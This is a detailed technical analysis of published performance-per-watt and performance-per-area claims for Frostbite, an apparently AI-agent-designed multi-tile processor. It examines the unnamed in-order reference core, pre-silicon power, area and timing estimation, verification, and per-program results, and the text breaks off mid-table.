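A simple in-order core is easy to beat on speed, but it may be harder to beat on performance per watt because its designers gave up speed to save energy. It also tends to do well on performance per area. By a rule of thumb named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's speed grows with about the square root of its area, so a core four times as large is only about twice as fast.

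Research on energy mostly supports this defence of the comparison. In 2010, Omid Azizi and colleagues modelled a large range of conventional designs, from simple in-order cores to out-of-order ones, and optimised the circuits along with the architecture. The fastest designs were about 6.5 times as fast as the lowest-energy ones and used about four times the energy. A dual-issue in-order core and a dual-issue out-of-order core together covered most of that range to within 3% of the best achievable efficiency. The reference core is therefore of a type that, when well made, comes close to the best efficiency of conventional designs at the low-energy end.

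If the reference core is a good example of its type, Frostbite's claimed 4.59-fold energy saving would be larger than the difference in energy between the fastest and the lowest-energy conventional designs in that study.

Arm's figures from 2011 support the same conclusion. Arm was introducing the Cortex-A7, a small in-order core, to work alongside the out-of-order Cortex-A15 in phones. On five small tests, the A15 was 1.9 to 3 times as fast, but the A7 was 2.3 to 3.8 times as energy-efficient. These are the vendor's own figures, and the A15 used a lot of power even for its time.

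A small out-of-order core can, however, be faster than an in-order one and use less energy. In 2019 Andrei Frumusanu of the website AnandTech ran SPEC programs on phones and found that the small out-of-order cores in Apple's A13 chip were 2.5 to 3 times as fast as Arm's in-order Cortex-A55 in a Qualcomm chip and used less than half the energy. Both chips were made on 7-nanometre processes, so manufacturing differences explain little of the gap.

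Part of the reason is probably that a slow core keeps everything around it switched on for longer. Frumusanu's figures covered the active power of the phone, including its memory. Take an invented case in which the rest of the device draws 0.2 watts whenever a program is running:

| | Time | Core power | Core energy | Energy with the rest of the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-order core | 3 s | 0.1 W | 0.3 J | 0.9 J |
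| Out-of-order core | 1 s | 0.4 W | 0.4 J | 0.6 J |

The in-order core does better when only the core's power is counted, but worse when the whole device's power is included. How hard the reference core was to beat therefore depends partly on what the company included in its power estimates.

The difference can also be small. When engineers implemented two open-source cores on the same 22-nanometre process with the same tools, the out-of-order C910 did about 1.6 times as much work per cycle as the dual-issue in-order CVA6S+ and was competitive with it in work per joule.

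These cases lead to very different estimates of how Frostbite would compare with a faster, out-of-order core. If the reference core had the same efficiency advantage over the out-of-order core as the Cortex-A7 had over the A15, Frostbite's held-out ratio of 3.83 would make it 9 to 15 times as efficient as the out-of-order core. If the reference core instead compared with the out-of-order core as the Cortex-A55 did with Apple's small cores, Frostbite would lead by a factor of less than 2. These comparisons are not evidence of which reference core the company used, and knowing only that it was in-order doesn't show whether its energy efficiency was weak or strong.

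### Compilers, vector instructions and caches

The implied 7.8-fold speed difference is hard to explain by parallelism alone. Four tiles, each as fast as the reference core, would together be at most four times as fast, and less on the sequential programs. An average tile would therefore have to be about twice as fast as a core more than four times its size. The tiles may be that fast, because one interaction can do the work of several instructions, and a tile that keeps its data close by should spend little time waiting. Alternatively, the reference core may have run poor code or had a low clock speed.

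To tell these apart, a reader would need the set-up on both sides. Faisal and TechSpot between them give the following:

| | Frostbite quad | Reference core |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | Vine | not given |
| Compiler | developed by the agents along with the chip | not given |
| Vector instructions | not given | not given |
| Caches | four L3 nodes, sizes not given | not given |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm | not given |
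| Clock speed | 800 MHz at synthesis, 500 MHz in layout | not given |
| Voltage | not given | not given |

C or C++ would be the natural choice for the reference core, since Architect Labs' illustration of the five-queens puzzle shows a C++ program beside the interaction net, and the original SPLASH-2 programs are in C. The compiler's settings matter at least as much as the language. Without optimisation, a C compiler typically writes every variable back to memory after each statement, and the resulting program can easily be several times slower. The company probably didn't leave optimisation off, but smaller differences in settings are easy to overlook.

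It is unclear which core had the better compiler. The agents could tune Frostbite's compiler to the chip, and to the ten search programs in particular. Compilers for conventional cores have to handle all kinds of programs, but developers have been improving the main ones, GCC and LLVM, for decades. Frostbite's compiler is new and may have a lot of room to improve.

The choice of algorithm can matter more than the compiler. The *n*th Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and the simplest recursive program computes each of those two separately, so it repeats most of its work. It makes 2.7 million calls to reach the 30th number, while a loop needs about 30 additions. The recursive version suits Frostbite because the two calls at each step are independent of each other. Running the same recursive algorithm on both machines is a fair test of the hardware, but it isn't a practical way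 to compute Fibonacci numbers on either.

Vector instructions are probably the most important missing detail. A vector instruction can add several pairs of numbers at once, such as four pairs of 32-bit numbers in a 128-bit unit, while an ordinary instruction adds only one pair. The core then fetches and decodes one instruction instead of four, which saves time and energy. Many small in-order cores have a vector unit, but a program uses it only if the compiler or programmer puts vector instructions in the code.

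The programs in the Frostbite suite most likely to gain from vector instructions are those that do the same arithmetic on long rows of numbers, such as matrix multiplication, image filtering, ChaCha20 and the FFT. JSON parsing and Huffman coding would gain much less. If the reference core ran without vector instructions, and using them would double its performance per watt on 10 of the 25 programs, Frostbite's average advantage would drop from 4.59 times to about 3.5 times (4.59 ÷ 2^(10/25)). If the core has a vector unit that went unused, the unit's area also lowered the core's performance per area.

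The same goes for other features that the test programs don't need. A commercial core usually has circuits for virtual memory, interrupts and debugging, because customers want to run an operating system on it. If the quad lacks some of these, part of its area advantage comes from leaving them out.

The area comparison also depends on how much cache each figure includes. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the memory cells for one megabyte of cache take up about 0.23 square millimetres, a quarter of the reference core's area, before counting the circuits around them. The quad's 0.792 includes its L3 nodes, so a fair figure for the reference core would include a comparable amount of cache. The comparison disadvantages Frostbite if the reference core's 0.895 covers only the core and its first-level caches, but favours Frostbite if it includes a large second-level cache that the small inputs never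 filled.

A core's energy efficiency depends on its voltage. At 0.9 volts, a circuit uses 65% more switching energy per operation than at 0.7 volts. Chip makers choose the higher voltage when they want a faster clock. A reference core running at its top speed would therefore be easier to beat on performance per watt than the same core at a moderate speed, but harder to beat on performance per area. Plotting energy per task against speed for each design would show this most clearly, and readers could then see Frostbite's advantage at equal speed or at equal energy.

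### What naming the core would allow

SiFive, which designs RISC-V cores, said that its P550 aimed for 30% more performance than Arm's Cortex-A75 in less than half the area. Because SiFive named the rival core, outsiders could test the claim. Chips and Cheese's *Inside SiFive’s P550 Microarchitecture* reports tests of the P550 on a development board, with comparison data from a Pixel 3a phone, whose chip contains the Cortex-A75.

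That test also shows that a core's name is not quite enough to judge a comparison by. According to the article, the P550's performance depends heavily on how a chip maker implements it. The chip on the board was made on a 12-nanometre process and had four P550 cores at 1.4 GHz with 4 megabytes of shared cache, while the phone's A75 cores ran at 2 GHz. Architect Labs would need to give the clock speed, voltage and cache sizes along with the name.

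With those details, anyone could buy a device containing the reference core, run conventional versions of the 25 programs, and measure time and power. If the company also published its own times and energies for that core, outside measurements should roughly match them. This would test the reference core's figure in every ratio before any Frostbite chip exists. Outsiders could also look up the core's CoreMark or SPEC scores, check whether it has a vector unit, and judge whether it is among the more efficient cores of its type.

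If the legal obstacle remains, the company could also compare Frostbite with an open-source core. CVA6, a RISC-V core with a dual-issue in-order version, would be a reasonable choice. Its RTL is public, so the company could run it through the same synthesis and layout tools as Frostbite, for the same process and voltage, and publish everything about the CVA6 side of the comparison.

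## How speed, power and area were estimated without a chip

The headline ratios depend on four numbers for each design: the clock cycles each program takes, the clock speed, the average power and the area. With no chip to measure, designers get the cycles by simulating the design, the clock speed from timing analysis, the area from the layout, and the power from simulated switching. Three formulas connect them:

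time = cycles ÷ frequency

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency + leakage

energy = power × time

The first term of the power formula is dynamic power, which a circuit uses when its wires switch between 0 and 1. Capacitance measures how much charge the wires and gates need to reach a given voltage, and activity is the average share of that capacitance charged each cycle. Leakage is the power that transistors lose whether they switch or not.

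Suppose a hypothetical processor needs 2 million cycles for a task. It has a capacitance of 1 nanofarad, an activity factor of 0.1, a supply voltage of 0.7 volts and 5 milliwatts of leakage.

| | At 800 MHz | At 500 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.5 ms | 4 ms |
| Dynamic power | 39.2 mW | 24.5 mW |
| Leakage | 5 mW | 5 mW |
| Energy | 110.5 µJ | 118 µJ |

At the slower clock, the task takes 60% longer but uses only 7% more energy. Dynamic power is proportional to clock frequency and run time is inversely proportional to it, so the switching energy is 98 microjoules at both speeds. The extra energy is leakage over the longer run. At a fixed voltage, clock frequency therefore has little effect on performance per watt, but performance per area is proportional to it.

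Frostbite has two published clock speeds, 800 MHz after synthesis and 500 MHz in the final layout, both on a 7-nanometre process. In their press accounts, neither Faisal nor TechSpot names the design tools or the process kit. They also don't explain how the company calculated power, whether it counted external memory, or whether the reference core went through the same steps as Frostbite.

### Cycle counts, ASL and Arcmodel

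Designers count cycles on two main kinds of model. An architectural model is ordinary software that imitates the main parts of a processor, and it is fast enough to test many ideas. An RTL simulation computes the value of every register in the actual design on every cycle. It is much slower, but its cycle count is exact for everything inside the chip.

Arcmodel, the team's system model in ASL, is probably the fast model on which the agents tested their changes. English would have been a poor choice because it can leave out details that a running model has to include. For example, "an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour" doesn't specify which neighbour the tile tries first, which piece of work it gets, or what happens when two idle tiles try the same neighbour in the same cycle. An agent writing the circuit and another writing its tests could each make a reasonable choice and end up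 with parts that don't fit together.

Chip companies already work this way. Arm's *Architecture Specification Language Readers' Guide* (2025) describes a different language with the same initials, which Arm uses to define exactly what each of its processors' instructions does.

Cycle counts from architectural models can be quite far off. Desikan, Burger and Keckler (2001), in *Measuring Experimental Error in Microprocessor Simulation*, compared a simulator with a workstation containing the processor it modeled. They corrected the simulator until its average error was 2% on small programs that each exercised one part of the processor. On larger programs from the SPEC suite of the time, the same corrections only reduced the average error from 40% to just under 20%. Gutierrez and colleagues (2014), in *Sources of Error in Full-System Simulation*, adjusted the simulator gem5 to match an Arm development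 board, but its run times on SPEC programs were still off by 13% on average.

Most of these errors arise because the model differs from the chip in some detail. Simulating Frostbite's RTL would avoid them and should be practical with programs this short. If the final cycle counts came from Arcmodel instead, an error of 10 or 20% on a typical program would be normal.

Even an RTL simulation needs an assumption about main memory, because main memory is on separate chips. A delay of 100 nanoseconds lasts 80 cycles at 800 MHz but 50 at 500 MHz. For a program that often waits for memory, a cycle count obtained at one clock speed is therefore wrong at the other. This matters less here because the inputs are small.

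### Checking that the circuit is correct

A cycle count is meaningful only if the circuit computes the right answer. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (2016) describes a pre-release bug in a dual-issue processor, the same broad type as the reference core. The logic that forwards results from one pipeline to the other was defective, so an instruction could read a wrong value. Ordinary tests can easily miss such bugs because they tend to appear only when several unusual conditions coincide.

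Formal verification treats the circuit as a set of logical formulas and searches for any state that violates a stated property. For example, a proof about a 64-bit adder covers all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion pairs per second.

The value of a proof depends on what property it proves and how much of the chip it covers. Architect Labs describes Frostbite as "verified end-to-end" by its AI systems, and Tom's Hardware lists "formal proof" among the topics of Downing's report. Some formal proof was probably involved, but neither phrase shows how much of the design it covered. It would be most useful to prove that every rewrite follows the rule for that pair of nodes, and that work stealing never loses or duplicates a node. Proving that the adders work would be easier but much less informative.

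Interaction nets make ordinary testing easier. Every complete run of a net ends in the same graph, whatever order the tiles work in, so engineers can check the simulated chip's result against that of a simple software interpreter running the same program. On a conventional multicore chip, two correct runs of a parallel program may differ, which makes a wrong one harder to recognise.

Bug fixes can also change the performance figures, though usually not by much. A fix may add logic to a slow path or an extra cycle to a common operation, so figures from before the last fixes tend to be slightly too good.

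### Why layout lowered the clock

In each cycle, signals leave one set of registers, pass through gates and wires, and must reach the next set before the clock ticks again. Timing analysis software adds up the delays along every such path. The slowest path sets the clock speed for all the circuitry that shares the clock.

A clock cycle lasts 1.25 nanoseconds at 800 MHz and 2 nanoseconds at 500 MHz. If those were the highest speeds Frostbite's design could reach after synthesis and after layout, respectively, its slowest path became about 0.75 nanoseconds longer between the two stages.

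Wires are the usual cause, because synthesis software has to guess their lengths. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance. Designers break up long wires with amplifying gates called repeaters, but each repeater adds delay and uses power. Wires also have to go around blocks of memory and crowded areas.

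Other effects appear only at this stage. The clock signal reaches some registers slightly earlier than others, so part of each cycle must be a safety margin. The supply voltage drops a little across the chip, which slows the gates furthest from the power connections. Neighbouring wires also interfere with each other's signals.

Some loss of speed is normal, but 37.5% is a lot. Modern synthesis tools can estimate gate positions in advance to avoid such surprises. The connections between tiles, or between tiles and L3 nodes, may have been longer than the agents had planned for. Or the agents may have stopped before fully optimising the layout, in which case a later version may be faster. Design Conductor's RISC-V processor, another AI design, reached 1.48 GHz on a 7-nanometre process kit. It was much simpler, and James points out in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*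 that it had no physical silicon either.

The change of clock matters a great deal for the 8.77. If the company calculated performance per area with the 800 MHz clock, the figure at 500 MHz would be

8.77 × 500 ÷ 800 ≈ 5.5

If it used 500 MHz, the 8.77 figure already includes the loss. The 4.59 figure would change little in either case, as long as the voltage stayed the same and the power estimate included the real wires.

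The reference core's clock speed matters just as much. If both designs ran at 500 MHz, the implied 7.8-fold difference in speed means that each of the quad's four tiles did about twice as much work per cycle as the reference core. But small in-order cores can run much faster than 500 MHz. Arm's Cortex-A55 ran at 1.8 GHz in Qualcomm's 7-nanometre Snapdragon 855. If the reference core ran at 1.8 GHz and the quad at 500 MHz, the quad would have to do 28 times as much work per cycle (7.8 × 1,800 ÷ 500 ≈ 28), or seven times as much per tile. This is hard to believe as an average over 25 programs, some of them sequential.

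The company therefore probably compared the two designs at similar clock speeds, or evaluated the reference core well below the speed a phone chip would use. Researchers often use an equal clock because it isolates the effect of the architecture, but it understates the performance per area of a core that can run faster. If the comparison used 500 MHz for both and the reference core can run at 1.8 GHz, Frostbite's lead in performance per area would fall from 8.77 times to about 2.4 times.

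### Area and the process kit

Area is the easiest of the four to estimate, because the layout fixes the outline of every gate and memory block, and a factory would make the chip to those dimensions.

The main risk in comparing areas is measuring the two designs differently. After synthesis, designers can add up the areas of all the gates, but a real layout needs gaps between them for wires. Gates often fill only about 70% of the layout, so a design with 0.7 square millimetres of gates would occupy 1 square millimetre. Comparing one design's gate total with the other's finished layout would shift the ratio by a factor of about 1.4. Faisal's figures of 0.792 and 0.895 square millimetres are close enough that such a mismatch could change which design looks bigger.

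The realism of the layout also depends on the process kit, a set of files describing the transistors, wires and manufacturing rules of a particular process, usually accompanied by a library of gates. Factories supply kits for their own processes under confidentiality agreements. Researchers often use ASAP7 instead, a free kit that Arizona State University developed with Arm to resemble a typical 7-nanometre process. Krishna and colleagues used ASAP7 for Design Conductor.

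No factory manufactures chips to ASAP7's rules. A design made with ASAP7 would need a new layout before tape-out, which could change its area, clock speed and power. Memory blocks are a particular weakness because projects that use ASAP7 often replace them with simplified stand-ins whose size, delay and energy are estimated. Frostbite has a local memory in each tile as well as the L3 nodes, so its results would be sensitive to those estimates. Memory figures from a factory's own design kit would be considerably more reliable because they would be based on the factory's data.

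### Power from simulated switching

Power is harder to estimate than area because it depends on the program being run. The usual method is to simulate the gates running the program and record how often each wire switches. Software then multiplies each wire's switching rate by its capacitance, calculated from the layout, and adds the leakage of all the transistors. It can estimate the power of each part of the design separately.

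A simpler method assigns every wire the same activity, such as 10%. It would work poorly for Frostbite because it would treat a program that occupies one tile the same as one that occupies all four.

Simulating every gate is slow, so engineers often record a short stretch of the program and assume the rest is similar. This is reasonable for matrix multiplication, which repeats the same steps throughout. It is riskier for the queens puzzle, where a recording from the start would show mostly idle tiles and miss most of the work.

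Powering down idle tiles complicates the estimate further. Stopping a tile's clock eliminates almost all of its dynamic power, but the tile still leaks current. Cutting off its supply also removes most of the leakage, but the tile then takes time and energy to wake up. If tiles often go idle only briefly, waking them could use much of the energy saved, so the simulation has to include the time and energy each wake-up takes.

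PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) reproduces two figures from the company's post: a floorplan of the multi-tile chip and a breakdown of its energy use. The company therefore estimated more than a single total for the whole chip. This is encouraging, but an architectural model can also produce such a breakdown, though less accurately.

The distinction matters more when AI agents do the designing. *What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Architecture 2.0* (2026), cautions that an optimiser must not treat a fast estimate of average power as the sign-off evidence needed for a final commitment. Sign-off is the last set of checks on a finished layout. Agents that tune a design on a fast estimate will keep some changes that look better only because of errors in the estimate. Recalculating power from the final layout would expose most of these changes.

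### What a different voltage or process would do

Voltage enters the formula as a square, so a small mismatch between the two designs matters. With everything else equal, the ratio of their switching energies changes by

(reference voltage ÷ Frostbite voltage)²

The standard voltage is 0.70 volts for ASAP7 and 0.75 volts for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. If the company had used 0.70 for Frostbite and 0.75 for the reference core, the difference in voltage would account for a factor of 1.15 in Frostbite's lead, which would fall from 4.59 to about 4.0 at equal voltage.

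Voltage could not plausibly explain the whole lead, because the reference voltage would have to be 2.14 times as high as Frostbite's (√4.59 ≈ 2.14). That would be 1.5 volts compared with 0.7, far more than a small low-power core would normally use.

A difference in manufacturing process could matter more, and the chips that contain the reference core may not use a 7-nanometre process. TSMC advertised its 7-nanometre process as using about 40% less power than its 10-nanometre one. If Architect Labs took the reference core's power from a 10-nanometre chip without adjusting it, Frostbite's lead would fall to about 2.75 (4.59 × 0.6) with both cores on the 7-nanometre process. Designers normally correct for such differences with scaling factors, but these are averages over many circuits and can be wrong for a particular core.

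Running the reference core through the same flow as Frostbite would make such corrections unnecessary, but that requires the core's RTL, which a company can get by licensing the core. Without the RTL, it has to rely on the vendor's published figures or on measurements of a finished chip.

### How far estimates are from real chips

Li and colleagues (2009), in *McPAT*, compared a widely used architectural power model with the published figures for four server processors. (They are a different group from the one that studied SPEC CPU 2026.)

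| Processor | Published power | Estimated power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niagara | 63 W | 56.2 W | −11% |
| Niagara 2 | 84 W | 69.7 W | −17% |
| Alpha 21364 | 125 W | 97.9 W | −22% |
| Xeon Tulsa | 150 W | 116.1 W | −23% |

All four estimates are too low, partly because the model left out some parts of the chips. The errors go in the same direction, so comparisons between the chips are more accurate than the individual estimates. Xeon Tulsa used 2.38 times as much power as Niagara according to the published figures, and 2.07 times as much according to the model. That ratio is off by 13%, although one of the estimates behind it is off by 23%. For Niagara 2 and the Alpha, the ratio is off by 6%.

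Estimates from a finished layout should be better than this, since they use the actual gates and wires, but they can't predict exactly how an individual chip will turn out. In 2003 Shekhar Borkar and colleagues at Intel reported that chips of the same design, made on a 180-nanometre process, varied by about 30% in clock speed and by a factor of 20 in leakage. Designers usually check timing for slow transistors at a low voltage, so that nearly every chip will reach the promised speed, but estimate power for typical ones. If Frostbite's 500 MHz comes from such a worst-case check, a typical chip would run faster, and comparing the 500 MHz figure with the measured speed of a typical reference chip would understate Frostbite's relative speed.

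Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, reports on Redwood, the company's previous chip, which is for running AI models. The company ran the design at 250 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and used the measurements to calibrate an estimate for Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It projected 1.75 times the throughput of the Jetson Orin Nano at about 47% less power, or 3.3 times the performance per watt. The Nvidia figure in that ratio was measured, so any error in the Redwood projection carries over in full instead of being cancelled by a similar error on the other side.

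If Frostbite and the reference core went through the same flow, many errors would cancel. A kit that makes every gate look 20% too efficient would flatter both designs equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Errors that affect one part of a chip cancel only if that part is equally important in both designs. Suppose that memories account for 60% of Frostbite's energy and 30% of the reference core's, and that their true energy is 50% higher than the estimate. Frostbite's total would rise by 30% and the reference core's by 15%, so the lead would fall to

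4.59 × 1.15 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 4.1

These shares are invented, but memories and the connections between tiles are the parts to check first because the two designs probably differ most there.

Ordinary modelling errors are unlikely to erase the lead. Even if the company had estimated Frostbite's energy 25% too low and the reference core's 25% too high, the true ratio would be about 2.75 (4.59 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25). The comparison's set-up is a larger source of uncertainty, particularly whether both designs used the same process and whether the reference core ran well-optimised code. Performance per area is less certain than performance per watt because it also depends directly on both clock speeds.

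## The results, program by program

One quad of Frostbite used less energy than the reference core on all 25 programs. The performance-per-watt ratio ranged from 1.15 on the Fibonacci program (fib) to 23.12 on the image filter (conv2d). Both programs belong to the held-out set, so the agents did not tune the design on either.

| Programs | Number | Performance per watt (reference core = 1) | Energy per run (reference core = 100%) |
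|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 4.59 | 22% |
| Search set | 10 | 6.02 | 17% |
| Held-out set | 15 | 3.83 | 26% |
| conv2d | 1 | 23.12 | 4% |
| fib | 1 | 1.15 | 87% |
| Held-out set without conv2d and fib | 13 | 3.66 | 27% |

The last row is calculated from the others. TechSpot points out that the ten tuned programs raise the overall average. The increase is 20%, from 3.83 to 4.59.

The two designs are almost tied on fib. They would use the same energy if the company's estimate for Frostbite were 13% too low and its estimate for the reference core were right. Errors of that size are common before fabrication.

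### How much one program matters

Without conv2d, the averages would be

held-out set: (3.83¹⁵ ÷ 23.12)^(1/14) ≈ 3.37

all programs: (4.59²⁵ ÷ 23.12)^(1/24) ≈ 4.29

The best result, conv2d, raises the held-out geometric mean by about 14% and the overall geometric mean by 7%. It would raise an ordinary average much more. If the other 14 held-out programs all scored 3.37, adding conv2d would bring the ordinary average to 4.69 and the geometric mean to 3.83.

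Dropping only the best result necessarily lowers the averages. Dropping fib as well brings them back up to 3.66 and 4.54, close to the published figures, so those figures do not depend on one outlier.

The averages don't show how most programs did. The held-out average would be 3.83 if the other 13 held-out programs all scored close to 3.66, but also if six of them scored 14.1 and the other seven tied with fib at 1.15. The real results are probably somewhere in between. The difference between those two cases matters more than the average to someone running one particular program.

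### What the gap shows about tuning

The search average is 57% higher than the held-out average (6.02 ÷ 3.83 ≈ 1.57). Tuning could easily have produced a gap this large. The agents kept 37 changes, and if each one helped the search programs just 1.2% more than the held-out programs, together they would account for nearly all of the gap (1.012³⁷ ≈ 1.56).

The two sets also contain different mixes of programs, but this explains little of the difference in their average scores. Sequential and branching programs together make up 30% of the search set and 27% of the held-out set, and recursive programs make up 20% of each. The shares differ more for parallel programs (30% of the search set and 20% of the held-out set) and staged programs (20% and 33%). Even if parallel programs scored four times as high as all the others in both sets, the search average would be only 15% higher than the held-out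 average (4^0.1 ≈ 1.15).

Differences within the groups could matter more, since programs in the same group can behave very differently. The results vary so much that even a random split would usually leave some gap between the two averages. Based on the scores of conv2d and fib alone, the standard deviation of the held-out ratios is at least a factor of 1.8. If the search ratios vary as much, a random split into ten and fifteen programs would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The other held-out ratios surely vary too, which makes such a gap more likely. The gap is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

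Pairs of similar programs, such as mergesort and quicksort or gemm and conv2d, would give a better test, because the agents tuned on only the first of each pair. If the tuned programs consistently scored higher, tuning would be the likely cause. Only gemm and conv2d can be compared, and the tuned gemm did no better than conv2d, since no program scored higher than conv2d.

### Where an energy saving can come from

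Parallel work makes a processor faster, but it doesn't save much energy by itself. Four tiles that finish a task in a quarter of the time, at four times the power of one tile, use as much energy as one tile. Finishing sooner saves only the energy that a chip uses regardless of how much work it does, mostly from leakage and part of the clock circuitry.

Suppose this fixed power accounts for 30% of the reference core's energy. A design that used the same energy for the work itself, but did it in no time at all, would save that 30% and nothing else. Its performance per watt would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times the reference core's. The same limit applies to savings of any other kind. If a design eliminates a share *s* of the reference core's energy and leaves the rest alone, then

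performance-per-watt ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

A ratio of 4.59 means using 78% less energy than the reference core, 23.12 means 96% less, and the 1.15 on fib means only 13% less. Neither leakage nor the caches is likely to account for 78% of a busy core's energy. Frostbite must therefore be saving energy in several ways at once, and most of the saving has to come from less switching per task.

Savings on this scale are possible because conventional processors use very little of their energy for arithmetic. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that a simple add instruction used about 70 picojoules on a 45-nanometre processor. The 32-bit addition used only 0.1 of those. Fetching the instruction from its cache used 25, accessing the registers used 6, and most of the rest went to control. The figures are lower on a 7-nanometre process, but arithmetic is still a small part of the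 total. A processor that does more arithmetic for each instruction it fetches can therefore save a lot of energy.

Horowitz's figures also support Architect Labs' argument for keeping data in small memories next to where the program uses it. He estimated that reading 64 bits takes 10 picojoules from an 8-kilobyte cache, 20 from a 32-kilobyte cache, 100 from a 1-megabyte cache and more than 1,000 from main memory. If a tile's local memory is much smaller than the reference core's first-level cache, each access might use half as much energy. Halving that part of the total would still fall far short of reducing the total by a factor of 4.59.

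### Why convolution gains so much

The explanations below are inferences from the design, as the ratios alone don't show their causes.

A two-dimensional convolution computes each pixel of the new image as a weighted sum of the pixels around the same position in the old one. With a three-by-three filter, each new pixel takes nine multiplications and eight additions. No new pixel depends on another, and the calculation doesn't branch on the data, so all four tiles can stay busy throughout with little need to steal work from each other.

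Convolution should suit an interaction net badly in one respect. Each old pixel contributes to nine new ones, and a value in a net has only one user, so the program needs nine copies of each pixel. Since the ratio is high, this copying can't add much overhead on Frostbite. Perhaps a single interaction can handle several numbers at once, which would spread the overhead of copying and rewriting over more arithmetic.

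Even so, the conv2d ratio of 23.12 is surprisingly high. The headline ratios imply that the quad drew about 1.7 times as much power as the reference core on average. If it drew that much on conv2d, it ran about 39 times as fast (23.12 × 1.69). Each of its four tiles would then have been nearly ten times as fast as the reference core, which is more than four times the size of a tile.

A tile could reach this speed if it had circuits for many multiplications per cycle. Or the reference core may have been slow on this program, for example because it ran without vector instructions. If the program used floating-point numbers (numbers that can have a fractional part) and the core had no circuits for them, it would have needed many ordinary instructions for each multiplication.

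Vector instructions can matter a lot for this kind of work. In 2010 Rehan Hameed and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, measured the energy that a chip with four simple processor cores used to encode video. Adding vector units and similar general-purpose improvements cut that energy by a factor of ten. Dedicated video hardware was still about 50 times as efficient as the improved chip, because about 90% of the improved chip's energy went to overhead.

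If the company didn't use vector instructions on the reference core, and they would have cut its energy on conv2d to a quarter, a fair ratio for that program would be 5.8 instead of 23.12. This correction alone would lower the held-out average to about 3.5, and the same correction would also apply to several other programs.

The result for gemm, the matrix multiplication program, would help settle the question because gemm also consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. A ratio close to 23 would suggest that the cause is Frostbite's arithmetic circuits or slow code on the reference core, while a much lower ratio would suggest something specific to convolution, such as the way neighbouring pixels share their inputs.

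### Why Fibonacci gains so little

The recursive Fibonacci program has a lot of parallel work because the two calls at each step are independent. Computing the 20th number, for example, produces 1,024 calls after ten levels that could all run at once, far more than enough to keep four tiles busy.

But each call only checks whether its number is small enough to answer directly and, if it isn't, does two subtractions and adds the two answers once they arrive. On Frostbite, the rest of the work is managing the net, which probably uses most of the energy. The program needs three copies of the number (one for the check and one for each subtraction), and has to create two new calls and connect both to an addition that waits for their answers.

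A conventional core does well on such a program. The code is perhaps a dozen or two instructions long and stays in the instruction cache. The core follows one branch of the recursion at a time, so it has at most about 20 unfinished calls to track, and their data easily fit in its fastest cache. It therefore rarely waits for memory, and the overhead that Frostbite's design is meant to avoid is already small.

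Having so much parallel work could even be a disadvantage. If the tiles opened all the branches at once, they would have to hold more than a thousand unfinished calls, and some might overflow from the local memories into the L3 nodes. A good runtime would avoid this by finishing some branches before opening others. It would still have to give every tile enough work, and moving such tiny pieces of work between tiles may use more energy than doing them.

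Frostbite could have been fast on fib despite the low ratio, because parallelism can make a program faster while saving very little energy. For example, if the quad ran the program four times as fast as the reference core at 3.48 times the power (both invented figures), its performance per watt would be 1.15 times the reference core's and its performance per area about 4.5 times (4 × 0.895 ÷ 0.792).

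### The five groups

Faisal and TechSpot give averages for the two sets but not for the five groups. The table shows the two extreme ratios in their groups, along with expected gains inferred from the design.

| Group | Programs (search + held-out) | Extreme ratio | Expected gain in speed | Expected gain in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 3 + 3 | conv2d 23.12 | Large, with all tiles busy | Largest where each piece of work contains a lot of arithmetic |
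| Staged | 2 + 5 | | Large in wide rounds, small in narrow ones | Moderate to large |
| Sequential | 2 + 2 | | Small, with one tile doing most of the work | Depends on the efficiency of a single tile |
| Branching | 1 + 2 | | Varies between programs | Moderate, unless the reference core often mispredicts branches |
| Recursive | 2 + 3 | fib 1.15 | Large | Small for tiny calls, larger for calls with real work in them |

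The group labels are only a rough guide. For example, the program lcs, which finds the longest sequence shared by two texts, fills in a table where each entry depends on the ones above, to the left, and diagonally up and to the left. All entries on the same rising diagonal can be computed together. For two texts of 64 characters, the table has 4,096 entries on 127 diagonals, an average of about 32 per diagonal. But the first and last diagonals have only one entry each, so the tiles would be partly idle at the start and end.

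The random forest program is in the branching group because each decision tree is a series of branches. But the trees don't depend on each other, so a forest of 100 trees has at least 100 independent pieces of work. Decoding JSON or Huffman-coded text is harder to divide up. Huffman codes vary in length, so a decoder can't locate the start of the next code until it has read the current one.

On sequential programs, Frostbite can save energy even when it is slower than the reference core. A tile with its L3 node has about 22% of the reference core's area, and if leakage is proportional to area, it leaks about 22% as much. It could therefore take 4.5 times as long on a task before leaking more energy than the reference core, provided everything else in the quad was fully off. Its switching energy could also be lower because its circuit is smaller and has shorter wires.

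The overall average of 4.59 is a poor guide to the sequential and branching programs, because there are only seven of them. If the other 18 programs averaged 5, these seven would have to average about 3.7. If the other 18 averaged 6, the seven would have to average only 2.3. Both cases are compatible with the published averages.

### What 8.77 times the performance per area implies

PC Format also reports the company's figure of 8.77 times the reference core's performance per area. That figure, the two areas and the 4.59-fold gain in performance per watt together imply that the quad was about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core and used about 1.7 times the power. It would therefore finish a typical program in about 13% of the time.

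The power estimate divides one average by another. This is valid if both are geometric means over the same programs, because the geometric mean of a set of quotients equals the quotient of the two geometric means, which is not true of ordinary averages. The calculation also assumes that the company used the two published areas and measured both ratios at the same clock speed and voltage.

Each assumption could be wrong. The table shows what would follow if the company had calculated performance per area differently but the published 4.59 still applied to the finished layout at 500 MHz.

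| How the company got 8.77 | Speed of the quad | Power of the quad |
|---|---|---|
| Published areas, same clock as for the 4.59 | 7.8 times | 1.7 times |
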